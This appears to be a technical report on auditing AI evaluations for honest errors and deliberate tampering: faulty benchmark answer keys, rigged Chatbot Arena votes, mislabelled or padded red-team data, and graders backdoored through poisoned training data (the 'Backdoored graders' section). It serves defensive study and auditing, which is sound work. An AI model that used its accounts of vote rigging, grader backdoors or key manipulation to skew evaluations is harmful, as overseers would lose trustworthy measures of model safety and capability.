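SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks, was prepared with unusual care. OpenAI had expert engineers review 1,699 candidate tasks, three to a task, and kept the 500 that seemed sound. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports a second review of 138 of these, which OpenAI's o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found material flaws in 82 of the 138 (59.4%). In 49 of the flawed tasks, the tests required a particular implementation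 and rejected other correct solutions, and in 26 the tests checked for features that the task description never mentioned. The overall error rate is therefore at least 82 in 500, or 16%, and could be higher because OpenAI did not audit the other 362 tasks.

FrontierMath, a collection of very hard maths problems written and vetted by mathematicians, had even more errors. In May 2026, Epoch AI, the research organisation behind it, announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. An update that June corrected 135 problems and removed 12, leaving 338, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026).

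| Benchmark | Items with errors | Share | What counted as an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 88 of 997 | 9% | Ambiguous question or wrong key |
| SWE-bench Verified | At least 82 of 500 | At least 16% | Flawed tests or task description |
| FrontierMath | 147 of 350 | 42% | Problem later corrected or removed |

The rate also depends on what counts as an error. The GSM8K figure, which Truong and colleagues took from an earlier revision of the benchmark, excludes faulty grading. When they had people check the first 100 questions and included faulty grading, about 30 questions were invalid, about 28 of them because of grading.

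Base rates are so high and variable that an evaluator can learn little about tampering from the number of errors. Suppose honest mistakes affect 16% of the items in a 500-item benchmark. The evaluator would expect 80 errors, with a standard deviation of about 8 if the errors are independent. A supplier who altered ten correct keys would raise the count to about 90, which is well within the normal range. The evaluator also rarely knows the honest error rate to within even a few percentage points.

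Comparing a wrong answer key with the original source can help show where the error came from. Land and Bikel found that many wrong labels had passed unchanged from older datasets into newer ones. If the source has the same wrong key, the supplier probably didn't introduce the error. If the source has the right key and the supplied file has the wrong one, the key changed after it left the source, though a conversion fault could be the cause.

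### Testing whether errors favour one party

A supplier who alters keys to win a comparison needs the changes to help one model more than its rivals. Honest errors have no such aim, so the evaluator can test which model the errors favour. Take the flagged items on which two models, A and B, got different results. Suppose there are 40 of these, and A passed 30 while B passed 10. If each item were equally likely to favour either model, the probability of 30 or more for A would be

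Σ C(40, k) / 2⁴⁰, for k from 30 to 40

which is about 0.001. Items that both models passed or both failed don't enter the calculation, because they don't favour either one.

But the two directions usually aren't equally likely. On a sound item that follows the Rasch model, a model with ability θ has odds e^(θ−b) of passing, where b is the item's difficulty. If exactly one of the two models passes, b cancels out, and the probability that it was A is 1/(1 + e^−(θ_A − θ_B)). Arena uses the same formula to turn ratings into win probabilities. If A's ability is 0.62 units lower than B's, A will be the one that passes on about 35% of the sound items where their results differ.

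The stronger model's advantage reverses on items with a wrong key. If each item has only two options, as when a judge picks the better of two replies, a model matches a wrong key by giving the wrong answer, which the weaker model does more often. A, the weaker model, should therefore win about 65% of the items on which the models differ, or 26 of the 40, even if every error in the key is honest. The probability of 30 or more wins is then 0.12, which is not suspicious. If A were the stronger model by the same margin, it would be expected to win only 14 of the 40 items when the errors are honest, and the probability of 30 or more wins would be about three in ten million.

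Flagging makes this problem worse because the screening methods select items that strong models fail and weak ones pass. An evaluator can get a more realistic null by taking other pairs of models with a similar gap in ability and counting how often the weaker model beats the stronger one on the same flagged items.

The binomial calculation also assumes that the items are independent, but benchmark errors often aren't, because one faulty source question may reappear in many variants. If the 40 items came from only ten source questions, 8 of which favoured A, the p-value would be 0.055 even assuming equal odds. An evaluator who tests every model on a leaderboard for favourable errors also needs to correct for the number of tests. A p-value of 0.001 would remain significant after a Bonferroni correction for 20 models but not for 50.

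The choice of items to audit can also make errors appear to favor or disadvantage a particular model. OpenAI audited tasks that o3 had not consistently solved, so the errors it found were bound to count mostly against o3, whatever their cause. Evaluators should select items for audit by a rule that treats all the models alike.

### Differential item functioning

Exam designers use the term differential item functioning for an item on which test takers of equal ability have different chances of passing, depending on the group they belong to. For AI models, the groups might be the supplier's models and everyone else's. One way to test for it is to add a term to the two-parameter model:

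log(P / (1 − P)) = a(θ − b) + γG

G is 1 for the supplier's models and 0 for the rest. If γ is zero, equally able models are equally likely to pass the item, whichever group they are in. If γ is 1, a supplier's model that would otherwise pass half the time passes 73% of the time. The evaluator should estimate ability from items outside the flagged set, because altered keys in that set would inflate θ for the supplier's models and hide part of the effect. Hardy and colleagues' coefficient doesn't take groups into account, so it can't be used alone to detect this kind of bias.

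A supplier may have only two or three models on a benchmark, which is too few to estimate γ for a single item. Pooling the flagged items gives more statistical power. Land and Bikel similarly checked how often each model agreed with labels their method had flagged as wrong. On the benchmarks for AI judges, Skywork-Reward V2 Llama 8B, a model trained to score other models' replies, agreed with 78% of those labels, compared with 38% for its peers.

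A gap that large can arise without anyone tampering with the labels. Land and Bikel suggest that the model's training set of 40 million pairs may have included the benchmark data, or that its developers may have tuned it too closely to public benchmarks. They couldn't examine the training data and call the result a screening signal, not proof. OpenAI found a similar effect on SWE-bench Verified, where models were more likely to pass a task's flawed tests if the task had been in their training data. In one task, the tests require a function called get_annotation that the description never mentions. A model that has memorized the original fix is much more likely to use that name.

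Honest errors can also hurt one model badly. According to Truong and colleagues, DeepSeek-R1 ranked third from the bottom on GSM8K before the benchmark was revised and second from the top afterwards. Errors in FrontierMath seem to have had little effect on rankings, even though an outsider could have suspected a motive, since OpenAI funded the benchmark and has exclusive access to part of it. *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, a short summary by the news aggregator backlist, reports that the corrections raised scores and left the rankings broadly similar. A significant directional test therefore justifies asking who could edit the answer keys and when the keys changed, but it doesn't answer those questions.

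### AI reviewers and poisoned datasets

Because expert time is scarce, evaluators increasingly use language models to review flagged items. The models can be good at spotting errors. When Truong and colleagues used OpenAI's o1 to review the first 100 GSM8K questions, 98% of the questions it labeled invalid were invalid.

Deliberate manipulation seems harder to recognise. In *Distributed Denial of Science*, Gyevnár, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2026) altered real research datasets on topics such as hiring discrimination and self-driving car safety to make them support false conclusions. They added misleading documentation and placed the files where AI research agents would find them alongside genuine data. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and their instructions did not mention possible manipulation.

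The agents flagged a problem with the altered data in only 27 of 450 runs (6%). They blamed a mistake in method or reporting in 23 of those runs and suspected malice in the other 4. Agents that had downloaded the altered dataset flagged a problem in only 7% of runs, so failure to find the files explains little of the low rate. Wording the research questions more critically did not reliably change the rate.

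The agents were using research datasets to answer a scientific question, so the 6% figure may not apply to a model asked to check a benchmark's answer keys. In further runs, Gyevnár and colleagues told the agents to audit each dataset's origins, compare it with related data, look for statistical anomalies and consider deliberate manipulation. Detection rose to 77%. An evaluator who adopts such a procedure should also run it on intact datasets to measure its false positive rate.

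Benchmarks contain many honest errors, so assuming that a wrong key is a mistake is a sensible default, but a reviewer who always assumes this will never report fraud. A reviewer who looks at one item at a time also can't see whether the errors across the benchmark favour one model. It would be safer to have the AI reviewer judge only whether each key is right, without telling it which models passed, and to run the directional test separately on the errors it confirms.

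## Detecting dishonest votes and ratings

Unlike an answer key, a vote between two chatbot replies can't be checked against a right answer, and honest people often disagree. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Chatbot Arena*, asked graduate students to act as experts and judge pairs of replies that visitors had already voted on. The visitors agreed with individual experts 73–83% of the time, and the experts agreed with each other 79–90% of the time. One odd vote is therefore no evidence of dishonesty, and a leaderboard's operator has to look for patterns across many votes.

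### How votes become ranks

Under Arena's Bradley–Terry model, an AI model with score sᵢ beats one with score sⱼ with probability 1/(1 + e^−(sᵢ − sⱼ)). The operator chooses the scores that maximise the log-likelihood, the sum of ln P(winner beats loser) over all votes. If one model beats another in 60 of 100 votes and neither has been compared with any other model, the fitted gap is ln(60/40), or 0.405. Leaderboards usually rescale the scores so that a 400-point gap means odds of ten to one, which makes this gap about 70 points. Chiang and colleagues also weight each vote by the inverse of the probability that the site would show that pair, so that frequent pairings don't dominate.

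Because the scores are fitted together, a vote can help a model that isn't in the pair. Suppose models A and B have each been compared only with model C. A won 60 of 100 votes against C, and B won 64 of 100, so B leads A by 30 points. If somebody adds ten votes for C over B, B's record drops to 64 of 110 and A takes the lead by 13 points. An operator who looked only for accounts that vote for A too often would miss these votes.

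### How many votes an attacker needs

*Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* added dishonest votes to about 1.7 million real ones. The simulated attacker recognised the target model's replies 95% of the time and did not vote when the target seemed absent. The attacker needed 381 votes to move the lowest-ranked model in the study up four places, and 3,127 to move the fifth-ranked model up four places to first. The lowest-ranked model was easier to move partly because it had 2,443 honest votes, compared with 47,703 for the fifth-ranked model.

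The attacker also had to request many pairs that did not include the target, about 24,000 for the lower model and 206,000 for the higher one. That is more than 60 pairs per vote, a pattern that is obvious in the site's logs. *Leaderboard Hacking* recommends that sites stop users from viewing many comparisons without voting. It also found that the number of dishonest votes needed grows roughly in proportion to the size of the dataset, so larger leaderboards are safer.

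An attacker who votes on every pair doesn't leave this trail. In simulations from *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (Min, Pang and colleagues, 2025), 20,000 such votes raised the target model by about ten places on average, compared with four when the attacker rigged only that model's own contests.

### Testing a single account

*Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* proposes a test for accounts whose votes don't look normal:

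1. Use past votes to estimate the probability that an honest user would cast each possible vote.
2. Compute T = −2 Σ ln P(vote | honest) over the account's votes. Unlikely votes make T larger.
3. Simulate many honest accounts with the same number of votes. The p-value is the share of them with a T at least as large as the real account's.
4. Flag the account if the p-value is below 0.01.

Suppose honest users prefer the higher-ranked model 75% of the time in every pair an account sees. A vote for the higher-ranked model adds 0.58 to T, and a vote for the lower-ranked model, called an upset, adds 2.77. Over 50 votes, an honest account averages 12.5 upsets and a T of about 56, while an account that votes at random averages 25 upsets and a T of about 84. The p-value falls below 0.01 at 21 upsets. About 90% of random voters reach that number, compared with 0.6% of honest ones. On a real leaderboard,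 every pair has its own win probability, so the test relies on simulation.

The 0.6% figure holds only if all honest users vote with the same probabilities, and they probably don't. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (2026) reports evidence that Arena votes violate the assumption that each model has a single score, and differences between voters are one possible cause. Someone who asks only about an unusual programming language may honestly prefer models that most people rank low. If such a user votes for the underdog 35% of the time instead of 25%, the test has about a 19% chance of flagging them.

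### Voters who copy the public ranking

In the experiments, the test caught attackers who always voted for the target and chose at random in other pairs. It failed against attackers who used the public ranking to vote in those other pairs. On a leaderboard of 129 models, each model appears in about 1.6% of pairs, so an attacker who casts 50 votes from one account encounters the target less than once on average, and nearly all of the account's votes can look honest.

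A careless copier might pick the favourite every time. This gives an unusually low T, but the account still passes because the test flags only high values. The chance that an honest account would have no upsets in 50 votes is less than one in a million, so an operator should test for low values too. A more careful copier could vote for underdogs at the normal rate and pass both tests.

If the operator knows how dishonest accounts vote, a likelihood-ratio test is better:

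Λ = P(votes | dishonest) / P(votes | honest)

The operator flags the account if Λ exceeds a threshold. According to the Neyman–Pearson lemma, no other test with the same false positive rate has more power. But if the attacker copies honest voting exactly, Λ equals 1 for every vote that doesn't involve the target, which leaves almost no evidence for the test to use.

The operator can create a difference by adding random noise to the published scores while keeping the true ones private. Suppose A truly beats B 55% of the time, but the published scores imply 45%. A copier will then vote for B 55% of the time instead of 45%. Each vote for B multiplies Λ by 1.22 (0.55/0.45), and each vote for A divides it by the same number. With a false positive rate of 1%, the test detects only 13% of copiers after 50 votes on such pairs, but 69% after 200. Doubling the shift, so that a true 60% appears as 40%,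 raises the detection rate after 50 votes to 67%.

However, even the smaller of these shifts changes the gap between two models by 70 rating points, enough to reorder closely ranked models. In the published experiments, more noise also improved detection but moved models further from their true ranks. An attacker may also be able to recover the true order from released votes, or average out the noise if each account sees a different version. Perturbation therefore seems better suited to a private ranking than to one that people use to choose models.

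### Duplicate votes and unlikely votes

Min and colleagues tested simpler defences. One suspends an account that gives the same response many times in a row, such as abstaining, and discards its next 200 votes. This removed 80% of the gain in rank for attackers who abstained whenever the target was absent, even when the threshold was 100 repeats. Attackers can avoid suspension by voting at random when the target is absent, though the likelihood test should then detect them.

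The likelihood test worked well against attackers who voted strategically on every pair. When about 20% of their votes were normal, detection dropped to 20%, while the attackers lost less than 15% of their gain in rank. A second version of the attack, which used only the public scores, was hard to detect even without normal votes mixed in.

Min and colleagues also tried filtering individual votes, which doesn't require identifying accounts. The filter discards a vote if the losing model's chance of winning, estimated from past results, was above a set limit. Strategic attackers still gained nine or ten places with the limit at 90%, and six or seven with it at 70%.

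The stricter filter also discards many honest votes. In a pair where the favourite wins 75% of the time, the filter removes every upset, so the remaining votes show the favourite winning 100% of the time. If the operator refits the scores on what is left, the gap between the two models will be too large. A new model with a low provisional score would also lose credit for its wins over higher-scored models.

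None of these methods helps when the votes are honest but the prompts are not a fair sample. *Leaderboard Hacking* simulated adding genuine votes from a single language, which moved some models up by as much as 15 places. An account that casts such votes can pass every test of its votes. The operator would need to compare the mix of prompts with that of earlier periods, or give each group of prompts a fixed weight in the ranking.

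### Stress tests on image ratings

Image quality researchers also average ratings from many people and need to remove unreliable raters. Saupe (2025), in *Adversarial Stress Testing of Outlier Detection in Subjective Image Quality Assessment*, simulated 250 datasets in which 30 honest raters and five attackers scored 20 images from 1 to 5. A search algorithm adjusted the attackers' ratings to do as much damage as possible under each removal method. Without an attack, the average scores were off by about 0.115 points.

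| Removal method | Error under attack | Honest raters removed | Attackers missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.372 | 0% | 100% |
| ITU kurtosis rule | 0.373 | 2% | 100% |
| ITU correlation rule | 0.432 | 23% | 97% |
| ITU repeated correlation rule | 1.582 | 93% | 39% |
| Average z-score | 0.212 | 5% | 48% |
| Log-likelihood | 0.217 | 9% | 50% |

The three ITU rules come from standards published by the International Telecommunication Union, and none did better than keeping every rater. The repeated correlation rule did worst because it removed nearly all the honest raters. Saupe notes that its threshold was designed for entertainment video and that a lower one might help. The z-score rule measures how many standard deviations each rating is from the image's average and removes raters whose average distance exceeds 1.

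The two simple rules missed about half of the attackers but still cut the error by more than 40%, probably partly because attackers have to stay fairly close to the honest ratings to avoid removal, which limits the damage. A leaderboard operator should therefore measure both how many dishonest accounts the filter catches and how far dishonest votes can still move the ranking after filtering.

Saupe also shows that a weak test can make a bad method look good. When five raters scored at random, the repeated correlation rule's results changed less than those of any other established method, so it appeared the most robust, but its results were also the furthest from the true scores. These simulations are only loosely comparable to Arena, because every rater scored the same 20 images, while Arena's voters see different pairs.

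### Why most flagged accounts may be honest

Suppose 100 of a site's 100,000 accounts are dishonest, and a test for dishonest accounts has a false positive rate of 1% and a power of 90%. The test flags 90 of the dishonest accounts and 999 of the 99,900 honest ones. Only 90 of the 1,089 flagged accounts, about 8%, are dishonest. Banning every flagged account would remove about 11 honest users for every dishonest one.

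The only easily found error rates from an operator's own test show the same problem. Chiang and colleagues compared each vote with past votes on the same pair to get a p-value. They combined the p-values with Fisher's method, which adds up −2 ln p, and checked the total at five random points in a user's first 100 votes. They tested 25 normal users and 25 anomalous ones, who had typed "hi" a hundred times or entered gibberish.

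At the stricter of two settings, the test flagged 14 users, 13 of whom were anomalous. Chiang and colleagues call this a true positive rate of about 90%, but it is the share of flagged users who were anomalous. The test caught 13 of the 25 anomalous users, so its true positive rate, or power, was 52%. It also flagged 1 of the 25 other users, a false positive rate of 4%, which is very uncertain because the sample is so small. At these rates, only about 1% of flagged accounts would be dishonest on the site with 100 dishonest accounts in 100,000.

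This version of the test would also never flag an attacker who rigs only votes between evenly matched pairs. Each of those votes adds at most 1.4 to the total, while the threshold rises by about 2 per vote.

False-discovery control sets the threshold according to q, the share of flagged accounts that the operator is willing to get wrong. In the Benjamini–Hochberg method, the operator sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest k for which the kth p-value is at most qk/m, and flags the first k accounts. If the tests are independent and the null model is right, on average no more than a share q of the flagged accounts will be honest.

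In the example with 50 votes per account, if the 100 dishonest accounts vote at random and q is 10%, the method would typically require 26 upsets instead of 21. It would flag about 44 dishonest accounts and four honest ones. A Bonferroni correction at the 5% level would require 30 upsets and catch only ten of the dishonest accounts. The operator would need millions of simulated accounts to estimate such small p-values. The method also can't correct for a wrong model of normal voting, so honest users with unusual tastes would still make up much of the list.

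The operator can give votes from flagged accounts less weight while it looks at login times, shared devices or payment for votes, instead of banning the accounts at once.

### Many accounts with few votes each

An attacker can weaken any account-level test by spreading the same votes over more accounts. The table shows the power of the likelihood test against random voters in the running example, with a false positive rate of at most 1%.

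| Votes per account | Upsets needed for a flag | Power |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7 | 17% |
| 20 | 11 | 41% |
| 50 | 21 | 90% |
| 100 | 36 | Over 99% |

Most honest accounts have cast fewer votes than any of these. By January 2024, Chatbot Arena had collected about 243,000 votes from 90,000 users, an average of fewer than three each. An account with three votes can't be flagged at the 1% level in this example, because even three upsets in a row would happen by chance 1.6% of the time.

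Pooling votes across accounts can recover some statistical power. Suppose a model normally wins 60% of its votes and receives 1,000 honest votes in a week, plus 100 dishonest ones that all favour it. It will win about 700 of the 1,100 votes, while the operator would expect 660 with a standard deviation of 16. The p-value is about 0.007, which would be suspicious if the operator tested only one model, but not after correcting for tests of 129 models. An update to the model could also produce the same increase.

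The other option is to make accounts and votes expensive. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* gives the attacker's cost as

⌈N/m⌉ × cost per account + N × cost per action + cost of identifying models

where N is the number of actions and m is the number each account can take before the site blocks it. Without defences, the total was only about $440, nearly all of it for training a program to recognise models. If each account could take 100 actions, moving the fifth-ranked model to first would require 2,060 accounts. Rejecting repeated prompts would add about $2.20 per action, or roughly $450,000 for the same attack, although this wouldn't work against a model whose replies carry a watermark that the attacker can read.

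### What operators do now

In January 2025, Arena had bot protection, rate limits and some detection of malicious users, and was adding logins and CAPTCHAs. *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots* (2024) also lists malicious-user detection among the site's filters. According to Khosravi and Huo, the official ranking notebook gives less weight to votes on the most repeated 0.1% of prompts, and a public file from August 2024 includes a scrambled identifier for each voter. Outsiders can therefore run account-level tests on that file.

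In *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, a policy last updated in April 2026, Arena promises to open-source its ranking code and release some votes. The policy doesn't describe a test for dishonest accounts or give a false positive rate. Entries from May to late October 2026 in Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* don't mention removing fraudulent votes. Arena may be keeping its methods secret so that attackers can't plan around them, but outsiders then can't judge how well the methods work.

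The changelog does show that normal voting can change. In May 2026, Arena began counting votes from ordinary chats that it had converted into comparisons. It found that these voters favoured the reply on the left and models from the company whose model they had been chatting with. Arena corrected the ranking for both biases. Any test of individual accounts would need the same correction, or a loyal customer of one company could look like a paid voter.

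## Checking red-team data for missing or mislabelled attacks

Red-team data has no normal pattern to compare records against. Red-teamers make their prompts strange on purpose, for example by encoding a request or hiding it in a half-finished technical document, so a record that looks unlike the rest may just be a good attack. Two honest teams can also write very different attacks, which a two-sample test would flag. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) compared AdvBench and HarmBench, two public collections of harmful requests, with 9,089 real user queries and found that the collections were about as far from each other as from the queries. Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attack traffic that could serve as a reference.

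### Regrading a blind sample

In the earlier example, the supplier relabelled 38 of 80 successes as failures, leaving 42 recorded successes in 1,000 attacks. To find the false labels, the evaluator draws 200 of the 958 recorded failures at random, mixes them with the 42 recorded successes, and has a second grader judge the stored replies without seeing the original labels. The evaluator includes the successes because a grader who knew that every reply was a recorded failure might expect to find only failures. *SARSteer* (2025), a study of models that take audio input, also hid which model and which defence had produced each reply.

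Suppose the second grader finds 8 successes among the 200 recorded failures, a rate of 4% with a 95% Wilson interval (a standard interval that works for proportions near zero) of 2.0% to 7.7%. At that rate, all 958 recorded failures would include between 20 and 74 successes. If 2 of the 42 recorded successes turn out to be failures, the error rate among recorded successes is 4.8%, with an interval of 1.3% to 15.8%. The true number of successes is probably between 60 and 114, so the reported 42 is too low.

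The 38 relabelled records are only 4% of recorded failures but nearly half of all real successes, so the evaluator should also report errors as a share of real successes. A small sample could miss the problem, because 50 recorded failures would include no mislabelled successes about 13% of the time.

The evaluator must also settle what counts as a success before anyone regrades the replies. Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, reviewed 76 red-teaming papers and found that 23 gave no definition of harm and only 5 developed their own. They also applied eight automated graders to the same 1,040 replies. All eight agreed on 928, and the other 112 contained 39 of the 48 successes that a human had marked. An evaluator with little time could regrade every disputed reply and a random sample of the undisputed ones. The random sample is necessary because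 graders can agree almost unanimously and be wrong, as *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) found.

### How often honest graders are wrong

Regrading will usually find errors even if the supplier is honest. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, checked an automated grader against human labels for 600 attempted attacks, then relabelled every disagreement blind. The table compares their results with those of *SARSteer* and four of the graders that Wan and colleagues tested.

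| Grader | True successes missed | True failures counted as successes |
|---|---|---|
| Search for refusal phrases (Wan and colleagues) | 15% | 2.7% |
| Llama Guard 3 (Wan and colleagues) | 6% | 2.0% |
| HarmBench classifier (Wan and colleagues) | 44% | 0.6% |
| OpenAI Moderation (Wan and colleagues) | 73% | 4.5% |
| Three-part grader (Timm and colleagues) | 24% | 2.3% |
| Language model grader (*SARSteer*) | 2% | 14% |

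These figures aren't strictly comparable. One person supplied all of Wan and colleagues' human labels, and two-thirds of Timm and colleagues' sample contained roughly equal numbers of replies that the grader had and hadn't flagged. If a file from the same models had a much higher share of unflagged replies, the grader would probably miss more than 24% of the successes.

Running the supplier's stated grader again on the stored replies is a better check for tampering than looking for an excess of missed successes, because honest graders can also err mostly in one direction. If the grader labels a reply a success and the file records a failure, either the grader's output varies between runs or somebody changed the label or the settings. Repeating the run shows how much the output varies. This check requires the exact grading prompt, model version and cutoff, all of which Wan and colleagues recommend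 that studies report.

Changing only the cutoff for counting an attack as successful can considerably change the measured success rate. When Wan and colleagues had a grader score replies from 1 to 5, the success rate was 4.6% if scores of 3 or more counted as successes and 1.3% if only scores of 5 did. The choice of grader can also change which model looks safer. Under one attack method, success rates based on human labels were similar for Llama-2 and Llama-3, at 4.2% and 5.0%. The rates were 4.4% and 1.9% with the HarmBench classifier, and 3.5% and 7.7% with OpenAI Moderation. A supplier who chose the grader after seeing these results could favour either model without altering any records.

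An evaluator who knows a grader's error rates can correct the reported success rate with the Rogan–Gladen formula, which epidemiologists use to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives it as

θ = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

where p is the recorded success rate, q₁ is the share of true successes that the grader catches, and q₀ is the share of true failures that it records as failures. With Timm and colleagues' error rates, a recorded rate of 8% becomes 7.7%, because the two kinds of error nearly cancel. A recorded rate of 4.2% becomes 2.6%. That second correction is fragile. If the grader wrongly flagged 1% of failures instead of 2.3%, the corrected rate would be 4.2%, and if it flagged 4%, the corrected rate would be 0.3%. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) therefore recommends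 intervals that include the uncertainty in the grader's error rates as well as in the test results.

The formula also needs error rates that apply to the file in question. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) notes that a larger regraded sample doesn't help if it doesn't represent the target data. A supplier who relabels successes after grading changes the error rates, so rates measured on another dataset would leave the tampering uncorrected. Human graders make mistakes too, and *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) shows that these mistakes distort the estimated error rates of the automated grader. Having two people independently label part of the sample gives some idea of how reliable the human labels are. Timm and colleagues did this for 20% of their sample and got a Cohen's kappa of 0.80, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected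 by chance.

The most pessimistic evidence comes from *A Coin Flip for Safety*, which collected 6,642 human labels and found that four automated graders did only slightly better than guessing. But people labelled only replies that another grader had already flagged as harmful. This left out most plain refusals, which are easy to grade, so the four graders should be more accurate on a whole file. It also means the study can't show how many successful attacks were missed by the grader that did the flagging.

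False successes matter most when an attacker tries many times and counts any flagged reply as a success. If a grader wrongly flags 2.3% of failures and its errors are independent, 100 failed attempts have a 90% chance of producing at least one "success". In one comparison in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, an attack that samples many replies to each request had the highest reported success rate but the lowest after correction for false flags. A rival or a company selling attack tools would benefit from false successes, while a developer vouching for its own model would benefit from missed ones.

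### Backdoored graders

A backdoored grader gives a verdict chosen by the adversary when a reply contains a hidden signal and otherwise grades normally. In *BadJudge*, Tong, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained such graders by altering their training data. Altering 1% of the data tripled the score of the adversary's model. With full control of the data, the adversary could raise its model's average score from 1.5 to 4.9 out of 5. In a separate test, altering 10% of the training data for a grader that screens prompts for toxicity made it pass toxic prompts between 83% and 89% of the time (the paper gives both figures).

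The adversary in these experiments controlled both the grader's training data and the model being graded. This is a strong assumption for an outside attacker, but less so for a supplier who provides its own grader. Testing the grader on ordinary replies would probably not reveal the backdoor, and running it again would produce the same wrong result. The evaluator should have people, or a grader from an unrelated source, regrade replies from the supplier's own model. If the supplier's grader misses far more successful attacks on that model than on others, the grader needs closer inspection. Tong and colleagues also found that averaging the weights of separately trained graders nearly eliminated the backdoor's effect.

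### Replaying attacks

Regrading shows whether a label fits the stored reply, but a supplier could have replaced the reply too. The evaluator can check for this by sending the same attack to the same model version again. One replay is rarely conclusive because a language model's output is usually partly random. Kaur cites Anthropic's report on Claude 2, in which 4 of 328 prompts led to a harmful reply. Anthropic sampled five replies to each prompt, and one of the four attacks worked in only about half of its samples.

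The evaluator can separate this variation from tampering by choosing attacks at random, without looking at their recorded outcomes, and running each one nine more times. Suppose 20 of these attacks each succeed in exactly five of ten runs, counting the original. If the records are accurate, the original is equally likely to be any of the ten runs, so about 10 of the 20 original outcomes should be successes. If only 3 are recorded as successes, the p-value, which is the probability of seeing 3 or fewer in accurate records, is 0.0013. When success rates differ between attacks, the expected number of original successes is the sum of each attack's share of successful runs.

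Replaying only recorded failures would be misleading, because an attack that works half the time will sometimes fail on its first run and succeed on the next, even if nobody altered the record. Replaying only recorded successes would also be misleading. If an attack works 10% of the time, only about 10% of its genuine successes will recur on a single replay. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) reports a reproducibility rate, which measures whether a weakness can be triggered again in independent trials. A low rate suggests that the attack is unreliable but doesn't show that the supplier forged the success.

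The replay must also match the original system prompt, sampling settings and safety filters. A developer may have changed any of these since the first test, which would make previously successful attacks fail. If the supplier hosts the model, the evaluator can check whether the supplier is serving the same version by using the test that Gao and colleagues applied to commercial endpoints.

### Repeated attacks

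A supplier can lower the attack success rate without falsifying any records by adding many versions of attacks that fail. If the original file has 80 successes in 1,000 attacks, adding 920 reworded versions of 20 failed attacks lowers the rate from 8% to 4.2%. Replaying the added attacks would only confirm that they are correctly labelled as failures.

*FUSE* (2026), a framework for testing dangerous capabilities, checks for near-duplicates by breaking each text into overlapping strings of eight characters and dividing the number of strings that two texts share by the number that appear in either. At a threshold of 0.80, the check flagged 38 of the framework's own 200 harmful queries as redundant, leaving 162 effectively unique ones. No two queries were identical, so a search for exact copies would have found nothing. Treating all 200 as independent would make confidence intervals too narrow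 by a factor of √(200/162), or 1.11.

Variants that are less alike can still succeed or fail together. Survey statisticians measure the resulting loss of information with the design effect, which Kaur applies to red-team data:

n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here n is the number of attacks, m is the average number of variants in a family, and ρ is the correlation between outcomes within a family. If 1,000 attacks come from 40 families of 25 variants each, the effective sample size, n_eff, is 294 when ρ is 0.1 and 77 when ρ is 0.5. If no attacks succeeded, the 95% upper limit on the success rate would be about 0.3% for 1,000 independent attacks and about 1% for an effective sample of 294, although Kaur warns that putting n_eff into a binomial formula is only an approximation.

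A wider interval is still centred on 4.2%, so it doesn't remove the bias from padding. The evaluator needs to count each family once, using the share of its variants that succeeded. In the padded file, this would group the 920 additions with the 20 attacks they came from and bring the rate back to about 8%, if the other attacks are distinct.

Grouping attacks by their text can miss families that share a technique but use different words. Timm and colleagues collected 67 building blocks for attacks, such as role-play framings and text encodings, and estimate that these could form more than 100 million valid combinations. A supplier could use a few of these building blocks to fill a large file without producing near-duplicates. The evaluator should therefore group attacks by technique as well as by wording, and treat the number of attacks as weak evidence of thorough testing.

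### Weak attacks

Attacks can be varied and still be too weak to reveal much. Timm and colleagues tested 1,000 attacks assembled at random from a set of building blocks and 500 that an experienced red-teamer assembled from the same set. They called an attack universal if it worked on more than 75% of the harmful requests in at least one of five domains. On Grok 4.5, 63 of the random attacks (6.3%) were universal, compared with 385 of the red-teamer's (77%). On Gemini 3.1 Pro, the figures were 18 (1.8%) and 231 (46%). A supplier who reported only the random attacks could make either model look far safer than it is.

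An evaluator can measure the strength of a supplied set of attacks by running it on a reference model with known weaknesses. If a trusted set succeeds 30% of the time on that model and the supplied set only 5%, the supplied attacks are probably weak, and a low success rate on the model under test is little evidence that it is safe. A well-defended reference model is also useful, because it helps show how often the attacks break acceptable models. Kaur describes a red-team campaign that breaks 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones. The campaign is then nine times as likely to fail against an acceptable model as against an unsafe one (0.9/0.1). If it broke 85% of acceptable models, it would be only 1.5 times as likely to fail against an acceptable one (0.15/0.1), even though it still broke 90% of unsafe models.

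Kaur counts an adaptive campaign as one trial, however many prompts it contains, because each prompt depends on the replies to earlier ones. A second trial would require a different person to start without knowledge of the first campaign.

Weak attacks can also be an honest mistake. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) compared attacks on image classifiers using a shared set of models and scored each attack by how close it came to the best result any method achieved. The same attack scored 90.9% in one software library and 26% in another. The paper attributes such gaps to details like the number of restarts. Results from a reference model can also be misleading if a supplier's attacks target weaknesses that only newer models have. Testing on several reference models reduces that risk.

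### Estimating omitted successes

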